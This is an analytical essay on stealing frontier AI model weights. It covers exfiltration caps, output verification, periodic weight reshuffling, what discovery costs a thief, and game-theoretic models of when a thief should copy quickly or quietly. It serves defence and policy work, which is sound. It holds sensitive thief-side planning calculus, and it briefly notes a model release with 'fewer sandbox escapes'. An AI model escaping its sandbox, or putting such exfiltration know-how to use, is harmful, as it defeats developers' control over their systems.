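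Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, one that takes days or weeks gives a response team a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may finish only when the model is no longer worth having. A cap slows a fast theft to days or weeks. Verification, backed by a team that acts on its alarms, can stretch that to months or years.

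Anthropic has started to build something similar, originally for another purpose. *Previous goals* records that the company's 2026 security goals included a way to "sign" a model's outputs so that it could trace them to a specific set of weights, because it worried that sophisticated attackers might modify a model to sabotage its work or serve their own ends. By October the company had a prototype running on production inference that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which Anthropic says has already caught one extremely rare and harmless glitch. The same system could probably also defend against theft, since an answer that the real model would not have given is a warning sign in both cases, though the roadmap doesn't present it that way.

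### Weights that change during the theft

A cap encourages the thief to copy slowly. Developers could also discourage this by altering the stored weights at intervals, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues considered this defence, which they credit to Shlegeris in 2023. They call it a moving target defence, security researchers' term for any scheme that keeps changing the system under attack.

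A developer who detects a theft before the copy is complete can make the stolen part incompatible with the rest, because many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If the developer shuffles the units in one layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the model behaves as before. But if a thief copied the first layer on Monday and the second on Friday, with a shuffle in between, the two layers won't work together.

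Changing the weights regularly gives the thief a deadline even if nobody has noticed the theft. With a new version every week and a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, a thief gets at most 140 gigabytes of any one version of a 2-terabyte model, or 7%. To finish within the week, they would need about 286 gigabytes a day, over 14 times what the cap allows. Taking longer doesn't help, because they have to start again on the eighth day. The cap only has to be tight enough to prevent a full copy between changes. With a cap of a terabyte a day, the developer would have to change the weights more often than every two days.

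Altering model weights every week without capping outbound data gives thieves a reason to copy quickly. A thief who takes 27 minutes can ignore a weekly change, while one who copies quietly over three months can't finish in time.

Periodically changing the weights also protects against a thief who comes back. If a developer interrupts a theft at 60% and leaves the weights unchanged, the thief can keep that portion and try to collect the rest later. Altering the weights after the interruption makes the stolen 60% useless for completing the copy. Few other steps a developer can take after a failed theft lower the value of what the thief already took.

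Choosing how to change the weights is difficult, because a thief might recognise and undo a simple reshuffling. The developer needs changes that are easy to make with the whole model but hard to reverse with only mismatched parts of it. It also has to change every copy, because a thief who finds one unaltered backup can go back to copying slowly. Brown and colleagues found this defence less promising than their watermark, even though a watermark can't stop a theft.

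### Weights that leave by the door

All of these defences concern the network. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre either through its internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive. The better the cap works, the more attractive physical theft becomes. Greenblatt counted this as a success for the cap, because defeating physical security requires someone on site, which is harder for a foreign intelligence service to arrange than a connection from abroad.

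When a thief copies the weights onto a drive in person, detection still has to come before the copy is complete, but the developer needs different tools, namely guards, searches, and rules about who may plug what into a server. Anthropic's controls already require a second employee to approve access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. Its own data centres are a newer problem. Anthropic admits that its work on isolated environments did not put a matching focus on physical security, and in October 2026 it added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres as it builds more of them.

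## What discovery costs the thief after the copy is complete

A thief still has a working model after the victim finds out, but the victim can now change the models it runs, warn the people the thief might attack, tighten its security and ask its government to punish whoever did it. How much this hurts the thief depends mostly on what the thief wanted the model for. A company that hoped to sell the model could lose nearly everything it expected to gain, while a state that runs the copy on a closed network for its own researchers might lose very little.

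### Uses that depend on the victim's ignorance

Some thieves might want the weights so they can attack the model's users. Many companies let AI agents read their email or edit their code, and an attacker who can make such an agent misbehave has a way into the company. Anyone can look for weaknesses by questioning the public service, but the developer can log the questions and ban suspicious accounts. With the weights, a thief can try millions of inputs unobserved and examine the model's internal calculations. An input that fools the copy will probably fool the same version in service.

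A developer that knows about the theft can remove most of this advantage. It has the same weights, so it can run the same search, probably with more computing power. It can then retrain the model, filter out the inputs it finds or withdraw that version. Withdrawing a model upsets customers who have built products on it, so a developer is more likely to do it if it has proof of a theft than if it only suspects one.

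Developers replace their models quickly anyway. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), vetted security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic reported that it was better at finding software flaws, as Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. A thief who copied Mythos Preview in April to study the version in service would have been studying an outdated one by the autumn, even if nobody had noticed the theft. (Some weaknesses probably carry over, since developers reuse data and methods from one version to the next.)

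Code-breaking is the extreme case of a secret that loses its value when the victim discovers it. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine only while Germany kept using the same machines in the same way. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley lost most of that traffic for about ten months. The navy made this change without knowing that the British were reading its messages. If it had known, it could have replaced the whole system, so Britain went to great lengths to hide its success and kept quiet about it for almost thirty years after the war.

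The thief benefits from the developer's ignorance only when using the model against the developer or its customers. A state that keeps the copy at home to write software or analyse documents therefore loses none of the model's usefulness if the theft is discovered. An intelligence service that stole the model to attack its users has a strong reason to avoid discovery. The codebreakers had a similar reason, because their method was valuable for reading messages the enemy had not yet sent.

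The thief also keeps what it learned about the rival model's capabilities, and that knowledge has intelligence value. Lohn (2026) noted in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, that outsiders could not try Mythos. He said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

### What defenders can do with a warning

People who expect an attack with a particular model can prepare for it, especially if they have the same model. Project Glasswing was this kind of preparation, although Anthropic was not responding to a theft. Anthropic expected other developers to build comparable models soon and wanted the makers of important software to fix its flaws first.

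In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan a general release, but gave early access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview at the launch would have had one immediately.

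Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers patched both. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. By the end of July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

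A thief who ran the same model on the same software would probably find many of the same flaws, so each one that defenders fix first makes the copy slightly less useful. Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software offers a little evidence for this overlap. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 entries as duplicates, which it defines as the same bug as another of its own findings. This suggests that the model sometimes finds the same flaw again. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, thought duplicates arose because other people were finding the same flaws first, but that doesn't match Anthropic's definition. The duplicates are only about 4% of the entries, though, and they can't show what a thief would find.

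Fixing the flaws is much slower than finding them. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source projects, and these maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, the proportion had hardly changed. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or about 12% (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

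VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. Cornelißen checked those numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and thinks part of the criticism rests on a misreading. The 217 covers only findings the ledger marks as fixed, and outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the 37,966. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products, which may be most of the benefit. The open-source figures therefore understate how much Glasswing would hurt a thief, but they are a fair guide to how long volunteers take when many reports arrive at once.

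A finished patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Owners often delay because some machines are hard to shut down and an update occasionally crashes the computer. Lohn points out that attackers can meanwhile reverse-engineer the patch, comparing the software before and after to find the flaw, and then attack computers that haven't been updated. AI speeds up this work, so a thief with a stolen model might find some of its most useful vulnerabilities by studying the defenders' patches.

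The thief would also have to sift through a large volume of reports, many of them false. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, by VulnCheck's count, and confirmed six as flaws of low severity. However, an attacker may need only one or two real flaws, while the defender has to deal with all of them. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals but is weak evidence about a state, which would use such flaws sparingly and hope that nobody noticed.

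Lohn mentions a different target, the backlog of thousands of unpatched flaws that the AI companies hold. A stolen list would lose value with every patch, and a developer that discovered the theft could rush out patches for the worst flaws. A stolen model would hold its value better because it can search for flaws in new software as well as old.

Perhaps less of this should count as a cost of discovery than it first seems. Anthropic started Glasswing without knowing of any theft, so a thief who had copied the model unnoticed would have faced the same patches. Discovery adds only the extra speed and effort that a known theft would prompt.

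A developer could, for instance, quickly give more defenders a version of the model without its usual filters. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The standard safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. The safeguards in the access tier for authorised attack testing blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. A thief would also run the model without the developer's filters, so vetted defenders could work on roughly equal terms.

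Glasswing-style patching hardly affects a state that uses the copy at home for research, for surveillance of its own citizens or to secure its own software. If the state uses the copy to break into foreign networks, patching removes the easiest targets, such as browsers that update themselves, but leaves hospitals and water companies that haven't installed an update since last year. Many other uses, such as weapons research or writing propaganda, don't depend on software flaws that defenders could patch.

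### Whether a thief gets a second chance

A developer that discovers a theft will close the hole the thief used and look for others. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because the labs would tighten their security so much in response. But he adds that he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. He makes both points in a footnote to a post he calls hastily written, and he doesn't develop either of them.

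Both could be right, over different periods. A company can close one known route very quickly. When Anthropic learned that contractors had reached Mythos Preview, it shut them out the same day. Securing a whole company against a state takes far longer, as Anthropic's slow progress towards isolated networks suggests. A theft would make the company more willing to accept slower research, but training security staff and rebuilding data centres would still take time. So for some months the thief might find the route it had used closed and the staff more alert, but much of the company's other security unchanged.

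Governments might also act, sometimes quickly. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast, and the Transportation Security Administration issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines that same month. Lohn proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might do something similar for AI developers, or at least make them report breaches. He regards the state laws in California and New York as generic on this point. But he also told the commission in April that CISA was short of staff after layoffs, and it would need people who understand AI developers in order to write good rules for them.

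Tighter security affects a state that uses the stolen model in secret at home if it plans to steal a newer one. It may also affect other would-be thieves. If one country's agents are caught copying OpenAI's weights, Anthropic and Google will presumably tighten their security too, making theft harder for every other country that was planning one. A spy can't prevent this by being careful, because another country's spies may get caught.

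### Charges, sanctions and chips

Breaking into a developer's network to copy its weights is a crime in the United States, but prosecutors can rarely arrest the people responsible when they work for a foreign state. In 2020 the US charged four members of China's military, all of them in China, with stealing records on about half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax. An employee who helps steal weights from inside a developer's office is much more exposed. Discovery could send that person to prison for years while doing very little harm to the state they work for.

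Diplomacy has not worked well either. Lohn remembers the optimism when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2015 and discussed ending hacking for commercial gain. He now hears less hope that China will hold back on principle. That history suggests that a state considering stealing weights would expect complaints and be willing to put up with them.

Congress has been working on stronger penalties, though mainly for distillation rather than theft of weights. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) was introduced in the House on 15 April 2026. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the Secretary of State would identify foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models and put them on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The government could then add them to the Entity List, which restricts what US firms may export to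 them. It could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets under US control and stop Americans from dealing with them.

The bill does not appear to be law yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it unanimously by July, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), but on 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the federal government to pass it. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record gives the bill's purpose as preventing foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. That might cover a stolen file of weights as well as a model trained on another's answers. Lohn doubts that the bill has enough "teeth" to live up to its title, but thinks it could help by making distillation explicitly illegal. That would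 matter less for a theft of weights, because the break-in is already a crime.

A narrower bill proposed in October would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but it would not punish anyone (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The US government's response to distillation gives some idea of how fast penalties would follow a discovered theft. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could impose sanctions on China over the "theft" of AI models (International Business Times, *American AI Companies Have Accused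 Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing*, 2026). Sanctions did not come as easily as the accusation, and nearly four months later Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions against the Chinese labs implicated in distillation. A theft of weights would be more clearly criminal and more alarming, so Washington would probably move faster.

Limits on advanced chips are probably the penalty that would hurt an AI programme most, since even a stolen model needs processors. They work best as a threat against a country that can still buy the chips. China already faces US export controls, and Lohn says its companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. The US loosened the controls in late 2025, but by April 2026 China had still not bought any of the newly permitted chips, apparently because its government wanted to promote its own industry. Threatening to ban those chips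 again would therefore put little pressure on China. Stricter enforcement against smuggling would hurt more, but the US has reason to do that whether or not anyone steals a model.

A state that keeps the model secret at home can still suffer these penalties, since a government can punish it without knowing what it does with the copy. But the government must know which state to punish. Running the model on a closed network produces no evidence of who stole it, so the victim would have to rely on traces of the break-in, its own spies or a defector. Penalties matter most to a country with a lot of trade to lose, such as an American ally with good access to US chips, and least to one already under sanctions.

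### The difficulty of selling a stolen model

A thief who wants money needs customers, and customers make the theft easier to discover and give the thief more to lose when it comes to light. Banerjee imagines that some states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights but doubts the weights are worth that much. A buyer gains little if freely available models are only a couple of months behind the best. Banerjee adds that a model reveals few of the methods used to build it.

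An unreleased model might be an exception, because nobody else would be offering anything as good. But Banerjee expects that a developer that discovered the theft would release its best model and outcompete the thief on price. That would be a terrible remedy for a developer that had withheld the model because it was dangerous, so the thief might be safer selling a dangerous model than an ordinary one. Buyers would still have to worry about sanctions, and the developer could recognise the model by a planted phrase if it managed to query the service.

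The thief could train a separate model on the stolen model's answers and sell that instead. This would remove most of the obvious evidence, but the accusation against Moonshot shows that a government may still name a company it suspects of copying, even when the new model has different weights. A Chinese company accused in this way could lose foreign business. Lohn notes that even major US firms use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an American developer. Some of those firms would presumably leave if they thought the model was built on stolen property.

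None of this troubles a state that wants the model for itself and has nothing to sell.

### Why penalties can't bring the copy back

Victims of other thefts can offer to lift penalties if the thief returns the property. When a museum recovers a painting, the thief no longer has it. But a thief who returns model weights may have kept a copy, and no inspection of a whole country's computers could rule that out. Punishment can make the thief regret the theft and may deter another, but it doesn't stop whoever has the model from using it.

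A government that wanted something in return for lifting sanctions would do better to ask the thief to promise not to steal again. The thief might break that promise too, but the developer would have some chance of noticing.

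## How a lasting copy changes the choice between stealth and speed

A thief who is willing to accept the penalties still has to decide when to act and whether to try to steal more than one AI model. Researchers have modelled similar choices for hackers in general. Two of these studies are useful for comparison because in one the reward stops when the hacker loses access, while in the other the hacker keeps whatever the attack brought in.

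### A game about holding on to a system

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete to control one resource, such as a password, a key or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. Neither player can see the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of time they spend in control, minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

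Suppose a defender changes every password and reinstalls every server every 10 days, and an attacker breaks in every 50 days at a random point in that cycle. Each break-in lasts until the next reset, which is five days on average, so the attacker controls the network 10% of the time. If a break-in costs more than five days of control are worth, the attacker does better to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues also conclude from their own analysis that a defender who can move quickly and cheaply can drive the attacker out of the game.

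Resets every 10 days do much less against a thief who wants model weights. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief needs 27 minutes inside the network, has to break in only once, and keeps the copy after the next reset. Staying longer doesn't increase the reward. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledged this limit of FlipIt, which they offered as a model of attackers who want persistent control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission".

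FlipIt becomes relevant again if the developer caps outgoing data. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day and an average stay of five days, the thief gets 500 gigabytes per break-in. Collecting a 2-terabyte model therefore takes about four break-ins, or more if the developer alters the weights in the meantime. Until the copy is complete, the thief has to keep regaining control, much like the attacker in the game.

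Later variants keep the same kind of reward. In *BG-FlipIn* (2025), players still earn by controlling a resource that they can't divide. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) mentions a variant in which the resource loses value over time. That variant would suit an ageing AI model, but the attacker's reward would still end when they lost access.

The variant closest to weight theft is *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016), which models the theft of business data. The attacker takes over a system gradually and gains a little from leaked information along the way. The defender can win back control, at least partly, but can't undo earlier leaks, which is also true of stolen weights. However, the attacker's gain in *FlipLeakage* builds up steadily during the takeover and continues for as long as they hold the system, whereas a weight thief gains almost nothing until the copy is nearly complete and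 then gets the full benefit.

### When to use a method that may work only once

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, ask when an attacker should use a "resource", meaning any way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. A resource might be a secret software flaw, an insider or a combination of the two. Using it may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the target might fix the weakness before the attacker has gained anything. Axelrod and Iliev compare this choice to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy.

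| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Meaning for a weight thief |
|---|---|---|
| s | The stakes, or what a successful use would be worth now | What the best model within reach is worth today |
| T | The threshold, or the lowest stakes at which the attacker will act | The least valuable model worth striking for |
| Pr(s ≥ T) | The chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period | The chance that such a model is within reach |
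| G(T) | The average gain when the attacker does act | The average worth of the models the thief strikes for |
| S | Stealth, the chance that the resource still works next period if the attacker uses it now | The chance of being able to steal again |
| P | Persistence, the chance that it still works next period if the attacker doesn't use it | The chance that unused access survives |
| w | The discount factor, or what a gain of 1 next period is worth now | The same |
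| V | The value of having the resource | The value of having a way in |

The attacker knows the current stakes. They don't know the future stakes, only how likely each level is. The value of the resource is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) and has a chance S of keeping a resource worth V, discounted by w because it comes later. If the stakes fall short, the attacker gains nothing now but has a chance P of keeping the resource.

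The equation has no term for losing G(T) later, so stealth affects only the chance of a second use. This fits model weights, because a thief who loses access after copying them still has the model.

A rule for when to act follows from comparing the two options. Acting now is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should act when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side represents the added risk that using the resource now will leave the attacker without it later. If using it doesn't raise that risk, S equals P, the threshold is zero, and the attacker should take everything worth taking. A quick copy is at the other extreme, with S close to zero because the thief expects to lose access.

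The threshold is easy to calculate when S is exactly zero and the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Write k for wP, so that T = kV. The stakes reach the threshold with chance 1 − T, and the average gain is then (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equation gives V = (1 − T²)/2 + T², or (1 + T²)/2. Since V is also T/k, it follows that kT² − 2T + k = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

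T = (1 − √(1 − k²))/k

For k = 0.9 the threshold is 0.63, and for k = 0.5 it is 0.27. So a thief whose access will probably last passes up 63% of opportunities to wait for a better one, while a thief who expects to lose access soon takes 73% of them. Both choices are sensible given how long each thief's access is likely to last. If the thieves don't discount the future, so that k equals P, each has about a one in seven chance of losing access before using it.

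The threshold also falls if the thief might be able to get back in. With w = 0.9 and P = 1, raising S from zero to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.52.

Axelrod and Iliev found the same pattern by treating the stakes as the roll of a die. They set w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. The best policy was to act on any roll when persistence was 10%, and to wait for a 4 or higher when it was 100%. They concluded that waiting is better when stealth is low, persistence is high and the biggest stakes are rare.

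Even if the copying is quick, low stealth is itself a reason to wait, because the thief will probably get only one attempt. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China's halt to rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97% of the world's exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have saved it for something more important. A thief who uses their only way into a developer to steal an ordinary model, a month before a much better one appears, makes a similar mistake.

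Whether the thief can wait depends on persistence, the chance that a means of access left unused now will still work later. For software flaws, Axelrod and Iliev thought persistence could be very high, since only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years had been independently rediscovered. They also expected persistence to fall, and attackers to act sooner, as more people put effort into finding flaws. Project Glasswing shows how much that effort has since grown, so a state that is saving a software flaw now has much more reason to use it soon.

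### Objections to the timing model

Axelrod and Iliev's paper received a lot of press attention. On a cryptography mailing list, Stephan Neuhaus asked whether it was an elaborate hoax, complaining that nobody could reliably estimate the model's inputs and that the paper didn't examine how much errors in them would matter. Hallam-Baker (2014), in *Timing of cyberattacks*, replied that the model gives the best time for an attacker to act, and predicts what attackers will do only if they choose optimally.

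Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, similarly complained that the case studies never give the inputs values and therefore don't use the formula. But he thought the concepts were very useful, and that it made sense to talk about stealth or persistence going up or down. That seems right for weight theft too. Nobody outside an intelligence service can put a figure on P for a particular developer, but it still helps to know that a lower P means an earlier theft.

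Boiten also called the model too simplistic in The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, exploited four flaws, and he said the attack would have failed if Iran had fixed any one of them. The model can accommodate this by treating P as the chance that all four flaws stay open. If each has an independent 90% chance of staying open for a year, P is about 66%. Axelrod and Iliev cite the four flaws as the reason Stuxnet's persistence was probably low.

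Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that a cyberweapon's persistence depends on who uses it and who defends against it, as well as on the weapon itself. Two states with the same way into OpenAI could therefore have different values of P and sensibly act at different times.

The most detailed criticism comes from Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They argue that the model defines the stakes too poorly to be useful and confuses them with the gain. They also object that it treats the stakes as random and unrelated from one period to the next, when tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that it leaves out losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany learned that someone had bugged Angela Merkel's phone. As a result, they argue, the model may encourage attackers to act "early and often".

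Axelrod and Iliev anticipated some of this. They say the estimate of the gain should include losses, and they mention, without exploring the idea, that stakes might depend on past stakes. But their examples set the gain equal to the stakes and assign no value to any loss, so an attacker who followed them would ignore the losses from discovery.

Paulson and Griffin drop the stakes and threshold and look for the best period τ in which to use the weapon. Its value is

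V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum, over every later period t, of w^t × (S^(t−τ) × G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ)) × L(t))

G(t) is the expected gain in period t, and L(t), a negative number, is the expected loss in any period after the victim has found the weapon. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to attack at once or not at all. Waiting can't help, because the gain doesn't grow and the victim may fix the weakness.

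They also ran simulations in which the gain moved up or down at random by a fixed step in each period. They chose the best time to attack in each simulated history after seeing all of it, which a real attacker can't do. In one simulation, small steps usually made the last period best and large steps favoured an early attack. In another, based on Stuxnet, larger steps made immediate use best less often, so the results don't give a simple rule about uncertainty.

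Their formula improves the treatment of a weight thief's losses but worsens the treatment of gains. It assumes that gains in later periods stop once the victim discovers the weapon, because a discovered weapon no longer works. A stolen model still works after discovery and only becomes outdated.

Suppose a stolen model's usefulness halves every year and the thief discounts each year by 10%. The model's total value to the thief is about 1.8 times its first-year value. A penalty that starts a year later and stays at the same level forever would add up to nine times its annual amount, so a permanent penalty of about a fifth of the first year's benefit would cancel the gain. If the penalty also halved every year, it would have to start out larger than the first year's benefit to do the same. How long the victim's government keeps up its sanctions could therefore matter more to the thief than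 how harsh they are at the start.

Paulson and Griffin tested their approach on the same four cases as Axelrod and Iliev and found plausible explanations for all of them, some of which differed from Axelrod and Iliev's. For China's routine cyber espionage, for example, Axelrod and Iliev suggest low persistence or high stealth against some targets, while Paulson and Griffin suggest uncertainty about future gains. Allan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told The Conversation that Axelrod and Iliev's model deserved credit for fitting past examples. But if two models can fit the same four cases once someone has picked suitable inputs, the cases are little help in deciding which model is right.

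### Comparing a quick copy with quiet copying

Axelrod and Iliev's attacker chooses when to use a resource, but a weight thief must also choose between taking one model quickly and trying to take several quietly. A simple calculation shows which facts affect that choice most.

Count the worth of the first copy to the thief as 1. Let m be the later-generation value, meaning the worth to the thief of each later generation's weights as a fraction of the first copy's. If m is 0.3, each new generation is worth 30% as much to the thief as getting the first model was. The calculation also needs three chances:

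- f is the chance that a quick copy finishes before anyone interrupts it.
- c is the chance that quiet copying gets the complete weights of any one generation.
- q is the chance that the quiet copier still has access when the next generation arrives.

Leaving out the cost of discovery, a quick copy is worth f on average. Quiet copying is worth c for the first generation, plus cqm for the second, cq²m for the third and so on, which adds up to c(1 + mq/(1 − q)). The quick copy is therefore the better choice when

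m < (f/c − 1)(1 − q)/q

With f = 0.9, c = 0.5 and q = 0.7, the limit is 0.34. A thief in that position does better to take one model quickly unless each later generation is worth more than about a third as much as the first. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

The first part of the formula, f/c − 1, measures how much likelier the quick copy is to succeed than the quiet one. The second part depends on how long quiet access lasts. The quiet copier keeps access for an average of 2.3 later generations when q = 0.7, and nine when q = 0.9. The limit depends heavily on both c and q, as the following values for f = 0.9 show.

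| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| c = 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

If the limit is 2, the quick copy is the better choice even when each new generation is worth nearly twice as much as the first copy. If the limit is 0.03, almost any interest in later models justifies hiding.

The chance f depends on the timing condition described earlier. If better monitoring or a cap on outgoing data lowers f from 0.9 to 0.6, with c at 0.5 and q at 0.7, the limit drops from 0.34 to 0.09. If f is no higher than c, the quick copy has no advantage. Regularly altering the stored weights has the opposite effect, because it lowers c.

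Some evidence about q comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins at many kinds of organisation and reports how long intruders went unnoticed. According to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median rose from 11 days to 14. That figure includes criminals who want an immediate effect, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers, according to longform.social's summary of the same report. Mandiant found that intruders in one espionage campaign, which used malware called BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

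If intruders face the same risk of discovery every day, the typical spy, with a median of 122 days before discovery, has a 36% chance of lasting six months. Intruders as good as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign, with an average of 393 days, have about a 63% chance. If a developer releases a new generation every six months, and f and c are as before, the limit on m is about 1.4 for the typical spy and 0.47 for the more skilled intruders. With a new generation every three months, the typical spy's limit falls to 0.54, because they would still be inside for more releases.

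These figures might be off in either direction. Mandiant can't count intruders nobody found, which makes spies look worse at hiding than they are. But a leading AI developer probably watches its network more carefully than the average victim, and a thief copying weights quietly has to move terabytes of data, which is more noticeable than reading email.

The harm that follows discovery pushes the thief towards stealth. Suppose discovery would lose the thief 0.2 of the first copy's worth, through sanctions, lost customers or the other harms described earlier. A thief who copies quickly expects discovery and loses the full 0.2. Assume that a quiet copier loses half of that on average, because the victim may find out much later or never. The quick copy is then worth 0.7, the value of quiet copying drops by 0.1, and the limit falls from 0.34 to 0.26. If discovery would lose the thief 0.8, the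 limit falls to zero, and such a thief should never choose the quick copy for its own sake.

The calculation also leaves out several things, two of them important. One is that it values the first generation at 1 and every later one at m, even if the thief failed to get the first. A thief who misses the first model and gets the second has no earlier copy, so the second may be worth the full 1. Correcting for this makes quiet copying more attractive and lowers the limit from 0.34 to 0.15.

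The formula also assumes that a quiet copier who fails with one generation can try again with the next. That makes sense if the developer replaced the weights before the copy was finished, but not if someone caught the thief. If every failure ends the thief's access, the limit rises to 1.49, and the quick copy is the better choice unless later generations are worth about one and a half times as much as the first.

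With the same f, c and q, the limit could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.49, depending on whether failed attempts expose the thief. The true limit is presumably somewhere between, since some would and others wouldn't. It would be a mistake to treat 0.34 as an estimate.

The formula also assumes that a thief who copies quickly never gets back in, but some would. Suppose the thief has a 50% chance of getting in once more, and then a 90% chance of copying a later generation. The limit rises from 0.34 to 0.56, because being noticed no longer means losing every later model. A developer that tightens its security after a discovery therefore protects its next model and also makes a quick copy less attractive, provided that would-be thieves expect the tightening.

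Other simplifications matter less or are harder to put numbers on. A real thief would also care how much each operation costs. The chances c and q would change over the years as developers improve their security, and m might differ from one generation to the next. How fast an old model loses its value strongly affects m, and there is better evidence on that than on any of the three chances.

### Hiding first and copying quickly later

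A thief could combine stealth and speed by getting into a developer's network, staying hidden without copying anything, and then taking the weights quickly when a model worth having appears. The thief would give up stealth only during the theft, when it is least useful.

*The 4th in the 5th*, an undated essay from the security company Recorded Future, compares a quick theft to a special forces operation, which is planned in secret, rehearsed and carried out at speed. The essay treats a single theft followed by a clean exit as the ideal operation for a state, because defenders can't thwart the mission once it has succeeded. A spy who has to come back for more keeps running that risk, and the essay considers exposure inevitable over a long enough stay. It argues from analogy and experience rather than data.

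Axelrod and Iliev's rule suggests roughly when a thief should wait. Suppose a better model will appear in six months, the thief has no copy of any leading model, and a quick copy is equally likely to succeed now or later. Ignoring discounting, the thief should wait only if the better model is worth more than 1/P times the current one, where P is the chance of keeping access for those six months. A typical spy has a 36% chance of lasting that long, so the better model would have to be worth nearly three times as much. For intruders as good as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign, about 1.6 times would be enough. The thief would also lose six months' use of the current model by waiting, so the real threshold is higher.

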